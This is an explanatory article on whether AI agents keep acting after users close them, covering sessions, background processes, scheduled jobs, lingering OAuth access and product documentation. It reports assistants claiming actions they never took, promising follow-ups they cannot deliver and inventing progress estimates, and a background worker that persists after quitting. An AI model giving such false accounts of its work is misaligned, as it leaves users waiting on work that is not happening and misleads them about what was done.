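# Misconceptions about whether an AI agent keeps acting after the user leaves

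## What can go on after a user leaves an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands), a browser or an email account. One request can lead to many actions, and the work may take minutes, hours or, if it recurs, months. Few people watch all of it. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes users who do other things while an agent runs, and users who stay to read its running log and wonder whether they are wasting their time.

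A user can leave an agent by closing the tab, quitting the app, shutting the laptop, logging out or deleting the chat. The user can then no longer see what the agent is doing and has to rely on a belief about it. The agent may still be running when the user thinks it has stopped, or it may have stopped (or never started) when the user thinks it is working. Researchers have rarely measured these beliefs directly. Most of the evidence comes from product documentation, software tests, reports by individual users and inference from older technology.

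Whether an agent keeps acting after the user leaves has become an everyday question because some personal agents now carry on between conversations. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) describes several: xAI's Grok Bot keeps named bots and their context across tasks, Meta's Muse pursues ongoing goals through connected applications and a persistent browser, and OpenAI's dots continue work between conversations and return to the user with decisions that need human judgment.

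The language model inside an agent computes only when something sends it an input. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) makes this point about companion apps, where even a good-morning message that seems spontaneous does not come from the AI deciding to start a conversation. An agent therefore goes on after the user leaves only if something, such as a program halfway through a task, a timer or an incoming email, calls the model again without a new request from the user. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of companion and assistant systems, describes an add-on, dylan-heartbeat, that calls the model after the user has been silent for a set period, to decide whether to send them a message.

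### A mailbox on a Friday afternoon

Suppose that on Friday afternoon a user asks an agent to tidy a mailbox and check it again every hour. The user clicks "Allow" when the mail provider asks whether the agent may read and change mail. Ten minutes later the inbox looks better, and the user shuts the laptop for the weekend. Real products offer similar features. OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* lists an hourly Gmail check for delivered packages among its examples.

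What happens after a user leaves an agent depends on five things that can end at different times: the window, the session, the running process, the recurring job and the grant of access.

The window is whatever shows the agent, such as a browser tab, an app or a terminal. Closing it does not necessarily stop anything else. For example, users can start background sessions from a screen in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Anthropic documents that these sessions keep running after the user closes that screen.

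The session is the continuing exchange between user and agent, and its history. It ends when the user or provider deletes that history, which may happen long after the last window closes.

A process is a running program, and what can end it depends on where it runs. On the user's own machine, it ends when it finishes or crashes, when the user quits the program that keeps it going, or when the machine shuts down. A laptop that goes to sleep usually suspends the process. A background process, which runs without a window, may outlast the program that started it. On a provider's server, a process ends when the work completes, fails or reaches a limit, or when somebody cancels it, and the state of the user's laptop doesn't affect it. The same distinction applies to older technology. According to *Will my jobs keep running?*, a help page for the data analysis web platform Galaxy, users can shut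 down their computer once a job has started, but they must wait for a file to finish uploading from that computer. Agent developers now plan for users leaving too. *Background execution*, part of the documentation for the AI application toolkit Genkit, recommends using the server for long research tasks and anything else that may outlast the browser tab.

Sharma and Shah (2026) argue in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* that the process is only one component of an agent's lifecycle, since a system may restart the process or move it elsewhere while the agent's identity persists.

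A recurring job is a stored instruction that starts the agent either at set times (a scheduled job) or when something happens, such as an email arriving (an event-triggered job). It lasts until the user deletes it or it expires under the product's rules. The agent may not need to be running between jobs. An hourly mailbox check will continue after the user leaves if the provider keeps both the schedule and the agent on its servers, but not if both depend on a laptop that is off. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* documents both arrangements, along with a third in which jobs run only while a session stays open.

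The grant is the standing permission that the user gave by clicking "Allow". Under it, the mail provider issues an access token, a string that lets whoever holds it use the account within set limits, usually for a short time. The provider often also issues a refresh token, which the application can exchange for new access tokens, as Google documents. The grant ends when the user or an administrator cancels it or it reaches an expiry date. The tokens can end sooner. For example, changing a Google password cancels both kinds, with some exceptions, according to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2025), a draft for an internet standard, also distinguishes the permission's expiry from the token's.

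By Saturday morning, the window is closed, the session is in the chat history, and the process that tidied the mailbox has finished. If the job runs on a server, it still starts the agent every hour while the user's laptop is closed, and the grant still gives the agent access to the mailbox.

A single action rarely ends all five. When a ChatGPT user deletes a chat, OpenAI pauses the scheduled task that belongs to it, but app permissions are managed on a separate settings page. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a preference that would remove an agent's access, integrations and scheduled jobs once the task is complete. The paper's audit of 30 AI products suggests that many fall well short of this. Of the 28 products to which such a control could apply, 11 had a documented way to revoke an agent's access and clear its working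 state. Of the 25 to which a control over scheduled and background tasks could apply, 14 had a documented way to pause or delete them. The audit recorded what companies document and did not test whether the controls work.

### Whether the agent can still act, and what the user believes

An agent is live if it, or something it started, can still act without a new request from the user. It can be live even when nothing is running. For example, an agent scheduled to check a mailbox at four o'clock on Saturday morning is live at half past three, although no process is working on the mailbox then.

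Setting liveness against the user's belief gives two ways of being right and two of being wrong.

| | The agent is live | The agent is not live |
|---|---|---|
| **The user thinks it is running** | Correct: the user expects the hourly checks, and they happen | False-run belief: the user counts on the hourly checks, but they have stopped or never started |
| **The user thinks it has stopped** | False-stop belief: the user thinks the closed laptop ended the checks, but they continue | Correct: the user thinks the checks are over, and they are |

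Users' reports contain something close to each error, though they cannot show how common either is. In the forum thread *AI stops when tab closes*, a user of the work-management tool Fibery writes that the AI chat stops when the tab reloads. The user wants long prompts to survive a reload, but also finds the supposed behaviour useful because the product has no stop button. A reply says that the AI does not stop on reload. If the reply is right, this user held a false-stop belief and was relying on a reload to stop the AI during what was apparently a bulk deletion.

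A contrasting report concerns Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In the forum request *Cursor should continue working in the background*, a user says the editor restarted in the middle of several tasks. The user reopened it four minutes later, found that it had stopped halfway through a script, and asked that Cursor finish whatever it had started by the time it reopens. This comes close to a false-run belief, although the user may have been expressing a wish more than an expectation.

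A lack of updates does not show whether an agent is still working. OpenAI documents that a scheduled task can complete and use up part of the user's allowance without posting an update. A silent agent may also be stuck, because a task that needs approval before it sends a message pauses until the user reviews it. A user who never checks may assume the paused task is still running.

The table also leaves out some cases. Some users have no belief about whether the agent is still acting, because they never thought about it. Whether it can still act may also be unknown. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents a procedure that checks whether anything can still act on a withdrawn permission. The procedure has three possible results: nothing can, something can, or the evidence is insufficient to decide. A timeout or an unreachable server counts as undecided,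 never as a successful shutdown.

### Access that outlasts the work

Zhu and Wang also point out that a stored credential or a timer can still cause an effect when every process is idle. In their account, the end of a process shows only that this process has ended, not whether its authority has passed to remote tasks, queues, timers or other credentials. It therefore helps to ask about access separately from whether a process is still running.

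| | Access to the mailbox is valid | Access to the mailbox has ended |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent is live** | The hourly check reads and moves mail | The check still starts but cannot open the mailbox; it can act wherever else it has access |
| **The agent is not live** | Nothing runs, but a valid token still opens the mailbox | Work and access are both over |

Suppose the user deletes the hourly job on Monday but leaves the grant in place. If nothing else can start the agent, it is no longer live, but the mail provider would still accept its tokens. Access that was granted for a task and is still valid after the task has ended is called residual authority.

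Remaining access to an account matters even when no agent will ever run again. The tokens that applications use to access mail accounts are commonly bearer tokens, and *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for their use, specifies that any party holding such a token can use it. The holder might be the agent, another program on the same server or a thief.

A breach that came to light in April 2026 shows how an intruder can use an AI product's access token without needing a running agent. An employee of Vercel, a web-hosting company, had signed up for an AI office product made by Context.ai and granted it "Allow All" permissions on a company account. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Context.ai's statement that an intruder appears to have used a compromised token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, which holds the company's Google mail and office accounts. The intruder then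 took over the employee's accounts and reached Vercel's own systems, according to VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets*. These are the companies' accounts as journalists relayed them. Context.ai calls the product deprecated, but the employee may still have been using it, so the case is better evidence about tokens than about forgotten tasks.

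An agent can also lose access before its job ends. Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), a software vendor's summary of Google's rules, lists several events that can make a refresh token useless, including six months without use and, if the token covers Gmail, a password change. The hourly check might then stay on the list of active jobs and start every hour, but fail each time because the agent can't open the mailbox. A user who looks only at that list might wrongly think the agent still has access.

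Sometimes it is unclear whether a job should still run. *ResidualAuth* (2026) opens with an agent that schedules a data export while it has permission. The organisation then revokes a grant it had made to the agent's manager. The paper concludes that the export must not proceed if it depended entirely on that grant, but may proceed if an independent grant also supports it. A system can decide this only if it has kept enough of the history of who granted what. The paper calls that information "residual authorization state". This differs from residual authority, which is a permission that has outlived its task.

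### Mistaken belief, forgetting, fault and choice

On Monday, a user opens their mailbox and finds that the agent moved forty messages on Sunday night. This could have happened in four ways, and the mail log would look the same for each.

The user may have believed that shutting the laptop ended the checks. One sentence of explanation on Friday might have corrected this false-stop belief. Or the user may have known that the checks would continue and then forgotten about them. In that case, the explanation would not have helped, but a reminder or an expiry date might have. Anthropic plans for such forgetting in Claude Code, where recurring session jobs expire after seven days, a limit that it says "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run".

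A fault occurs when the user correctly understands what the product should do but the software does something else. For example, a user deletes an hourly job on Friday and the screen confirms the deletion, but the job still runs on Sunday. Users and companies can disagree about what counts as a fault. In *Cursor should continue working in the background*, Neculai_I_Fantanaru reported the interruption of running work as a bug that made Cursor unusable. The reply on the company's behalf classed the report as a feature request, since closing the app is expected to interrupt whatever is running, and recommended the company's cloud agent, which does not need the app open.

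The last possibility is that the user wanted the agent to work through the weekend and knew that it would, in which case they made an informed choice and nothing has gone wrong. Kochar and colleagues similarly propose that background agents may run only if the user has affirmatively chosen to let them. A product's defaults can fail to meet this condition. For example, connecting a financial account to ChatGPT may create a weekly finance update, and OpenAI's help page includes an answer for people who ask why they received one they did not create. These users did not choose the update, and they did not forget it either, because they never set it up. If they assumed that nothing was scheduled, their error is closest to a false-stop belief, except that they never knew the job had started.

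An investigator can't tell the four histories apart without knowing what the user believed on Friday, which a log of the agent's actions does not contain. Asking the user on Monday is less reliable, because by then they have seen the outcome. The user may not even have access to a log. *A Life of Its Own* distinguishes writing a record, reading it back later and showing it to the user, and finds that systems differ in which of these they do. Two of them, pulse and Sentient, feed their records into later prompts, but that does not mean the user can see them.

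## Why users expect an agent to stop when they close it

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to include a direct question about whether users expect an AI agent to keep working after they leave. The closest studies cover how people picture agents, how they decide on permissions and how they would brief an AI on a long project, so any explanation of why users wrongly believe an agent has stopped or is still running is partly inference.

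These studies are hard to compare. Many of them examine mental models, the internal pictures of how a system works that people use to predict what it will do. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, note that some researchers interview people while others have them think aloud, predict a system's behaviour or draw it, and that each method assumes something different about what a mental model is. Their example of a harmful mistake concerns what an agent can read rather than how long it can act. In it, a user believes that a coding agent cannot read files listed in .gitignore (a list of files that version-control software should leave out) and so sends sensitive data to an outside provider.

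### What studies of agent users have found

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) is the closest usability study. Most of its 31 participants used chatbots frequently, but none had used an agent before. Each worked on two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides, with either Manus or OpenAI's Operator, two agents that can control a browser. Participants thought aloud for 20 minutes per task while an interviewer watched over a video call.

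The interface gave participants few clear cues in advance, so they formed their ideas about the agent from what happened as they used it. Both products have a "Take Over" function, which lets the user control the agent's computer for a step such as signing in and then hand it back. When Operator asked for help signing in to Google Slides, one participant thought they had to make the slides themselves and complained that it was "throwing the job back at me". Another wondered whether hiding the progress log would make the agent faster. That participant suspected that the display was linked to how the agent ran, but the question was about speed, not stopping.

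The study also recorded something close to a false belief that the agent was still running. Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, such as a website's bot detection blocking the agent. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users did not notice that anything had gone wrong. "I didn't realize it was failing," said one. These users had the agent in front of them, so a user who has left would probably notice even less. But no participant was asked to leave an agent running and come back, so the study can't show what they would have expected if they had closed the tab. Two participants wanted a pause or stop button, which suggests that they had no obvious way to halt a run.

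Inexperience is only part of the explanation. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Fourteen of the interviewees used AI assistants daily. Even so, the practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could observe and review, such as outputs, file changes and logs, and were less sure about activity behind the scenes. Work that continues after the user leaves is almost by definition behind the scenes. However, the study was about permission decisions, and its general finding about visibility does not show whether practitioners would expect an agent to stop or keep working after they closed its window.

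One study gives some reason to doubt that users expect an agent to stop when they close it. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Compass vs Railway Tracks*) asked 16 professionals at their own institution, all experienced with long-running AI tools, to write two briefs for a project lasting a few months, one for a human colleague and one for an AI. The AI briefs averaged 346 words and the human briefs 175. Participants worried that the AI would press on through an ambiguity without pausing. "An AI system I kind of will assume will just steamroll right ahead," said one, who then asked how to make it stop. Seven of the 16 wrote rules for when the AI had to check in with them.

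The participants overestimated how long an agent would keep working on its own. But the researchers had told them to imagine months of work, so they had little reason to suppose that it would end with the first reply. No agent ran during the study, and nobody closed a window. The participants' check-in rules also assumed that the agent would stay active. One told the AI to report at least once a day, and another wanted a progress document updated every 24 hours. An agent that has finished its run and has no timer can do neither until someone writes to it again. A user who gives these instructions to a product that works this way could wait for reports that never come.

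People also overestimate simpler assistants. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) screened 11,429 Python-related conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from April 2023 to May 2024. A language model flagged 754 candidates, which the researchers annotated by hand. In 450 of them, about 4% of the 11,429, a prompt relied on an ability the assistant lacked, such as browsing the web, running code or remembering an earlier session. The assistant explicitly refused in only a minority of these conversations. In some of the others, it replied as if it had complied, which gave the user no reason to doubt that it had the ability.

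The researchers stress that a log cannot show what a user believed, since people sometimes try an impossible request to see what happens. Their assistant also had no tools and could not act between messages. Their closest finding to the question of whether an agent keeps acting after the user leaves is that users expected the assistant to remember more across sessions than it did, which is different from expecting it to act after the conversation.

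These studies provide better evidence that users overestimate what an AI can or will do than that they mistakenly think it stops when they close it. For now, support for the second idea comes from individual reports, such as the Fibery user who relied on reloading a tab to stop the AI, and from plausible explanations of why people would believe this.

### Where a false-stop belief could come from

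A user may assume that closing a window stops the program, because plenty of ordinary software works that way. Closing a video tab, for example, stops the video. But mail keeps arriving while the mail app is closed, and logging out of a social network does not usually cancel a user's scheduled posts. These analogies do not measure what users believe, but they show that a user cannot tell from older software alone whether an agent will stop, because they would still have to decide whether it is more like the video or the mail. Some agents, such as Cursor's desktop agent, are like the video and stop when closed.

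A permission screen that explains when the agent will use its access might not correct this expectation, because users may not read it closely. In a review of earlier work, Salerno and colleagues cite studies in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and had limited understanding of them, and others in which people paid less attention to security dialogues the more often they saw them. A user who gives an agent access to a mailbox may likewise learn little about whether the agent will open it after they leave. But those studies concerned phone apps and security warnings, and users may pay more attention to an agent's request because it is newer or because the stakes seem higher.

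Another explanation is that users have learned from years of using plain chatbots that nothing happens after the model replies until they write again. This is true of those chatbots, but it no longer holds when the same text box starts an agent that has a timer or a long-running process.

There is indirect evidence that people treat a chat as finished once the chatbot has replied. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) searched two large public chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, for requests for later action, such as reminders or a message when a job finishes. No candidate from either log passed review. People in those logs asked for text rather than later action. Commands to voice assistants, by contrast, supplied 114 of the 293 requests in the final set. Perhaps people expect a voice assistant to act later but don't expect that of a chatbot. But the logs would look the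 same if users had never thought about it, or if they used their phones for reminders. Plain chatbots also couldn't act later, so the lack of such requests is weak evidence about people who now use agents.

The lack of any signal after a user closes an agent can leave them unsure what it is doing, but does not by itself explain why they think it has stopped. *Calm Agent*, a 2026 position paper, notes that users have to open the agent's interface and read earlier messages to understand the current state of a task. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists conveying what an agent is currently doing, and what side effects it has had, among the unsolved problems of agent design. Both papers argue from experience with design and do not measure users' beliefs. The participants who watched Operator freeze saw no sign of progress, and many still did not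 conclude that it had failed. The belief that a closed agent has stopped must have another source, such as a habit carried over from other software.

Some agents do tell users when they have run. A user quoted in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, an agent people can host themselves, sends a Telegram message after every run, even when it has found nothing new, so that user would be unlikely to think it had stopped. But notifications do not always help users understand what an agent is doing. *PrivWeb* (2025), a paper on privacy protection for web agents, found that users often ignored or misunderstood notifications full of technical detail such as raw code or web addresses.

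Products respond differently when a user closes them, so what a user correctly learns from one can be wrong for the next. *A Life of Its Own* found that some companion systems treat a user's absence as a social signal or a reason to consider making contact, while assistant systems mainly treat it as time for background work. Even agents from the same company can respond differently to a closed window, as Cursor's desktop and cloud agents do.

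Products also change over time. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of the tool that lets ChatGPT run Python code. OpenAI introduced it in 2023 as an option for paying subscribers and later turned it on by default, so whether a user was right to expect it depended on the date and their subscription. Beliefs about what happens when a user leaves an agent can go out of date in the same way. Product documentation is good evidence that the behaviour varies, but it cannot show that users carry a rule from one product to another. To test that, researchers would need to give the same agent to people who have used different products and ask them what closing it will do.

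### When an assistant promises to report back

False-run beliefs have a cause that is easier to observe because it appears in the assistant's own replies. For example, a user asks for a reminder, and a chatbot with no timer says it will send one tomorrow. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment, meaning a promise of later action that the agent's tools and setup cannot carry out. Whether the promise can be kept is already determined when the model makes it, so a checker can detect the problem immediately from the reply and the setup.

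They distinguish it from two similar failures. In a false action claim, the assistant replies "Reminder set" although no tool call set one. In an unanchored promise, the assistant has a reminder tool and promises a reminder, but never calls the tool. In all three cases, the user may leave believing that something is arranged.

To measure how often models do this, the researchers gave their 293 requests to four small open-weight models (which anyone can download), each with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Depending on the setup, the models had no tools, a few basic tools, or basic tools plus a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass work to human staff. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9% of their responses contained one of the three failures. A frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4% of its responses. It usually avoided the problem by declining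 or asking a question, but it also sometimes made a promise without calling the tool needed to keep it.

The percentages don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose all 293 requests as ones that invite a promise and wrote just over half of them from templates. An automated judge did the labelling and agreed moderately to well with human annotators. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the judge was the model being tested. The study included no users, so it shows that models produce misleading promises but not how many people believe them.

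Part of the cause is what developers tell the model. According to Tang and colleagues, developers usually describe the model's tools to it but almost never say whether it will run again after its reply. When the researchers added this information in a short statement, the small models' failures fell by nearly half in setups where the request was impossible. The statement made no difference where a scheduler was available. In those setups, the model could have kept its promise but didn't use the tool.

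Individual reports show that some users do believe the promises. In the OpenAI forum thread *Let me get working on that for you*, a user describes waiting 20 minutes for ChatGPT to finish before confirming that it could not work in the background. In *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, a user who relies on ChatGPT to compensate for memory problems reports sometimes realising only weeks later that promised work had never arrived. They estimate that they received more than a thousand such promises, which nobody can check, but their account shows that a user with no separate reminder to look for the result can believe for weeks that the work is under way.

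Made-up progress reports can keep users waiting longer. In *ChatGPT can't give me a timeframe properly*, a user waiting for a study course reports being given an estimate of 30 to 45 seconds. Three hours later, the estimate was still under a minute. A reply in the thread explains that the estimates were guesses, since ChatGPT could neither tell the time nor work in the background. When a TechRadar journalist gave ChatGPT a long transcription job, it responded that "Stage 1 is in progress". After several more failed attempts, it finally responded that it could not keep working between messages. A chatbot's description of its own abilities is weak evidence, but this one fits the outcome, since the journalist had to get the pages transcribed one at a time.

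Unlike in the benchmark, the users in these cases had asked for a piece of work, not for a reminder or a later message, and the assistant brought up the delay itself. Tang and colleagues' requests would not capture such cases, so the absence of requests for later action in public chat logs does not mean that empty promises are rare there.

Coding agents have produced the same kind of reply. In August 2025, a Cursor user filed the bug report *GPT 5 responds with report back when done*, which describes an agent that says it has started a large task and will tell the user when it is done, after which the thread ends. The user suspected that the model was trying to use a feature that existed only in OpenAI's own interface. The user who filed the 20-minute report similarly suspected that the cause was ChatGPT's deep research function, which does work for several minutes before it returns a report.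 Neither user could verify the explanation.

The promise sounds credible, though, because some products do have features like this. OpenAI offers developers a background mode that starts a long task on its servers and lets their software check on it later, and ChatGPT now has scheduled tasks. To the user, a promise backed by one of these features may read exactly like one that no feature supports.

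Empty promises to keep working might also contribute to the opposite error. A user who has waited in vain several times could reasonably conclude that nothing happens after the reply, and then assume the same of an agent that does keep working. No study has tested this. If it happens, the most experienced chatbot users may be among those most confident that a closed agent has stopped.

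## Whether closing the window stops a running task

Closing the window stops a running task when the window and the agent are part of the same program. If the agent runs in another process or on a company's server, it usually keeps running. The evidence is mostly companies' documentation of their own products. Forum reports and staff replies cover some of what the documentation leaves out, but each describes a single case.

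An agent works in a loop. A program sends the user's request to the language model, the model returns an action such as a command to run, and the program carries out the action and sends back the result. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit. The model normally runs on a company's servers, even for agents that people call local. Whether closing the window stops the task depends on where the loop runs, which may be inside the application the user closes, in a separate process on the user's computer, or on a provider's server.

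### Agents that run inside the application

A plain Claude Code session, started by typing "claude" in a terminal, runs the agent's loop in that terminal. Anthropic documents that the session ends when the terminal closes, since no program is left to send the model its next input. Files the agent has already changed stay changed, so a task can end halfway through an edit. Cursor's desktop agent also stops when the user closes the editor, according to the company's reply to a user whose script stopped partway.

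If the user exits while certain work is still running, such as a subagent (a helper agent that the main agent started), Claude Code warns that the work will stop and offers to move the session to the background instead.

An agent's loop can also run in a browser tab. Hercules' product announcement *Background Agents* says that its chats now run on the company's server and continue if the user closes the tab or loses the connection. This suggests that either event could previously interrupt a chat, though Hercules does not say so.

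Closing a window does not always quit the application. On Windows, some desktop apps keep running in the system tray, the row of small icons beside the clock. *Codex Stays in the Tray When You Close It* (2026), a post by a user who wanted OpenAI's coding app to quit, describes a test on one computer. The user pressed the close button while a script counted the app's windows and processes every second. The only visible window disappeared, but all 16 processes remained. A search of the process list for "codex" found three processes but missed the main one, which was named ChatGPT.exe.

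The post also summarises complaints from GitHub and OpenAI's forum. Some users asked for the close button to quit the app and learned that this was not currently possible. Others reported that processes remained even after they chose Exit from the tray icon.

If a process is still running after the window closes, the app has not quit, but an agent may not be working. The author did not test whether a task in progress also continued. It probably would, since the programs that carry it out were still running.

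Users can also make the opposite mistake and assume a task is still running after the computer has gone to sleep. Sleep suspends the agent's loop along with everything else on the computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Codex settings* (2026) warned in April that Codex "may stop working" if the computer sleeps, and recommended a setting that keeps the computer awake during a task. OpenAI's *Codex app settings* lists the same option. Without it, a user who starts a long task in the evening may find most of the work undone in the morning.

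Closing a laptop's lid can put it to sleep even if the agent's app is keeping it awake. In *Add option to disable computer sleep while an agent is running*, elijahcarrelgrailbio asked Cursor for such a setting. The company replied that Cursor already keeps the computer active while an agent runs, but cannot override what macOS does when the lid closes. The newsletter AI blew my mind reports that users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer work, also had to keep their laptops awake with Claude open before it gained a cloud version.

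If the computer stays awake but loses its connection, the agent can't get another action from the model until the connection returns. A command it has already started, such as a test run, may still finish. The task may then continue or stop, depending on whether the program keeps trying to reconnect. These are inferences from how the loop works.

Logging out of the computer normally closes the user's applications, including the agent. Signing out of the agent's account removes the credentials that the program needs to call the model, so the next step would probably fail. Some people run Claude Code on a remote machine through SSH, a way of opening a terminal on another computer. Anthropic tells them to start Claude Code inside tmux or screen, programs that hold a terminal open on the remote machine, so that the session keeps running after they disconnect.

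### Agents that run in a separate process

Claude Code's background sessions keep running after the user closes the screen that lists them, because a separate service, the supervisor, runs each one as its own process. The user can attach a terminal to a session and type to it as usual, then close that terminal without stopping the session.

In an attached background session, the usual ways of leaving a terminal program, such as typing "/exit" or pressing Ctrl+C twice on an empty prompt, detach the terminal but leave the agent running. A user could easily think either one stops the agent. Pressing the left arrow key once on an empty prompt turns a plain session into a background session, so two terminals that look alike may behave differently when closed. Anthropic's "/status" command shows which kind of session is open.

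Moving a session to the background can also disturb the task. Claude Code waits about ten seconds for a running shell command to finish, then usually stops it and moves the session. The agent keeps no record that the command had started and may run it again. Rerunning a test matters little, but rerunning other commands could send a message twice or repeat a change to a database.

Background sessions usually survive when the computer sleeps. Their processes resume when it wakes, but a session that was in the middle of a response may be frozen, and opening it makes the supervisor restart it. Shutting down or restarting the computer stops background sessions. When the user returns, a session that was working appears as failed if it last made progress within the past 48 hours, and as stopped otherwise. Opening the session restarts it from its saved conversation, but the agent does not continue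 the interrupted work until the user sends a message asking it to. A user who assumes that shutdown works like sleep could therefore return to an unfinished task.

If the supervisor fails on macOS or Linux, its sessions stop unless a new supervisor connects within about a minute. Anthropic does not describe what happens to a running background session when the network drops or the user signs out. Background sessions use the same stored credentials as ordinary ones, so signing out may well interrupt both.

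The forum report *Removing remote access leaves IDE paralyzed AND keeps running intrusive agent* describes a problem that a Cursor user found in July 2026 or later. The user turned off remote access for a chat they had controlled remotely and quit Cursor, but still found a separate agent process on the computer. The process also started whenever the user opened Cursor's Agents window, and it made the whole workspace available remotely without a clear request for consent.

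A Cursor employee confirmed in reply that the process continues "by design" after the user quits Cursor. It was a local worker that lets the user direct agents from the web or a phone. To stop it fully, the user had to turn off Remote Control in the settings and remove the machine from a list on Cursor's website. The employee agreed that it was fair to criticize the lack of a clear choice for each session.

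A worker on the user's computer acts only when something sends it work, so an idle worker doesn't mean an agent is running. But if a cloud task is already using the worker, quitting the editor would not stop that task from running commands on the computer.

### Agents that run on a provider's server

When the loop runs on a provider's server, the user's window only displays it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* describes two such services. ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks and finished documents, runs in the cloud when a user starts it on the web or a phone. Codex Cloud runs coding tasks on computers that OpenAI manages, where the tasks can continue while the user's computer sleeps. Cursor runs each of its cloud agents in a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own desktop. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code cloud session keeps running after the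 user closes the laptop, and the user can check on it from another device.

A cloud task runs on a server, so closing the tab, quitting the app, putting the computer to sleep or losing the connection should not stop it. Signing out of the website probably doesn't stop it either, but this is an inference. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the browser can continue after the user leaves the conversation. A Work task can also continue in text after the user hangs up a voice call.

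Cloud tasks can stop for reasons other than a closed window, and a user who has left may not find out. ChatGPT's cloud browser pauses when it needs information or confirmation, and stops if a website requires the user to sign in. Someone who asks it to collect quotes from five businesses and closes the tab might return to find it waiting for their input on the second.

A Claude Code cloud session stops after a period of inactivity, and Anthropic then reclaims its virtual machine. Waiting for the user can count as inactivity, so a session can expire before the user approves the agent's request to use an outside service through a connector. A background session on the user's own computer keeps its process running while it waits for permission.

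Reopening an expired cloud session restores the conversation, but most unfinished work does not resume by itself. Shell commands and subagents have stopped, and the session's own scheduled tasks are gone. A user who sees the whole conversation might assume that the work survived too. Claude Code tells the agent which commands and subagents stopped, and the user can ask the agent to restart them.

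A user of Replit, an online platform for building software, reported the opposite in *AI Agent continued running and consuming usage even after closing workspace*. They wrote that an agent seemed stuck in a loop and that charges kept rising after they refreshed the page and left the workspace. They could find no clear stop button, and at one point could not log back in to look for one. They asked whether the agent was supposed to keep running after they left, but the thread contains no answer from Replit.

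An agent that kept running on Replit's servers would explain everything the user reports, but so would one that stopped when the user left, if the charges for its earlier work appeared late. The report doesn't show which happened, because it includes no record of what the agent did or when each charge arose.

### Agents split between two machines

Some products run the agent's loop on one machine and the tools or the window on another. For these products, neither "local" nor "cloud" describes well what happens when the user closes a laptop.

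Cursor's *My Machines* describes a setup where the agent's loop runs in Cursor's cloud but commands and file edits run on the user's own computer. A worker program on that computer stays connected until the user stops it. If the computer sleeps, the loop may continue on the server, but it can't act on that computer. According to Cursor, the worker also can't start or continue an agent session if a firewall cuts it off from the main servers.

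According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, a cloud session keeps running when the user closes the desktop app, but loses access to the computer's files, local tools and browser. A task that needs a local spreadsheet could not finish, though one that needs only online services could. Some Cowork users can still choose to run tasks locally, but only before a session starts. Others have a newer interface that runs every task in the cloud. Whether closing a laptop stops a Cowork task can therefore depend on where the task runs.

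Claude Code's Remote Control lets a user start a task on a computer and follow it from a phone, but the task still runs on the computer. Closing the phone app leaves the task running, while closing the terminal on the computer takes the session offline. A Remote Control session is easy to confuse with a cloud session because both appear at the same web address. Anthropic tells users to choose a cloud session if their computer will be off. OpenAI's desktop app has an equivalent feature, and OpenAI's *Working on your phone* tells users to keep the computer awake, online and signed in to the same account as the phone.

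If the network drops, an ordinary Remote Control session keeps trying to reconnect for as long as the outage lasts, but a server started with the command "claude remote-control" exits after roughly ten minutes.

### What current documentation covers

The table below covers tasks already in progress. "Implied" means the company says the task runs on its servers but does not state the effect of that event. "Not stated" means the pages named in the last column do not cover it, and "not checked" means the comparison uses no official documentation for that product. The table has no column for logging out because the pages do not make clear what it does to a running task.

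OpenAI has changed its products often enough to make older advice unreliable. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* first says that the agent is no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work, but further down it still describes agent mode as "currently available" on paid plans. OpenAI has also merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app, so instructions for the separate app may be outdated.

| Agent and mode | User closes the window or app | Computer sleeps | Connection drops | Basis and date |
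|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Discontinued | Discontinued | Discontinued | OpenAI, undated |
| ChatGPT Work, web and mobile | Cloud browser tasks can continue; implied for other work | Implied to continue | Implied to continue | OpenAI, July 2026; OpenAI, 1 December 2026 |
| ChatGPT Work, local | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI, 1 December 2026 |
| Codex, local | Not stated | May stop; a setting keeps the computer awake | Not stated | OpenAI, April 2026 |
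| Codex Cloud | Implied to continue | Can continue | Implied to continue | OpenAI, 1 December 2026 |
| Claude Code, plain session | Ends with the terminal | With Remote Control, reconnects on waking; otherwise not stated | With Remote Control, keeps trying to reconnect; otherwise not stated | Anthropic, 25 November 2026; Anthropic, undated |
| Claude Code, background session | Continues | Pauses, then resumes | Not stated | Anthropic, 25 November 2026 |
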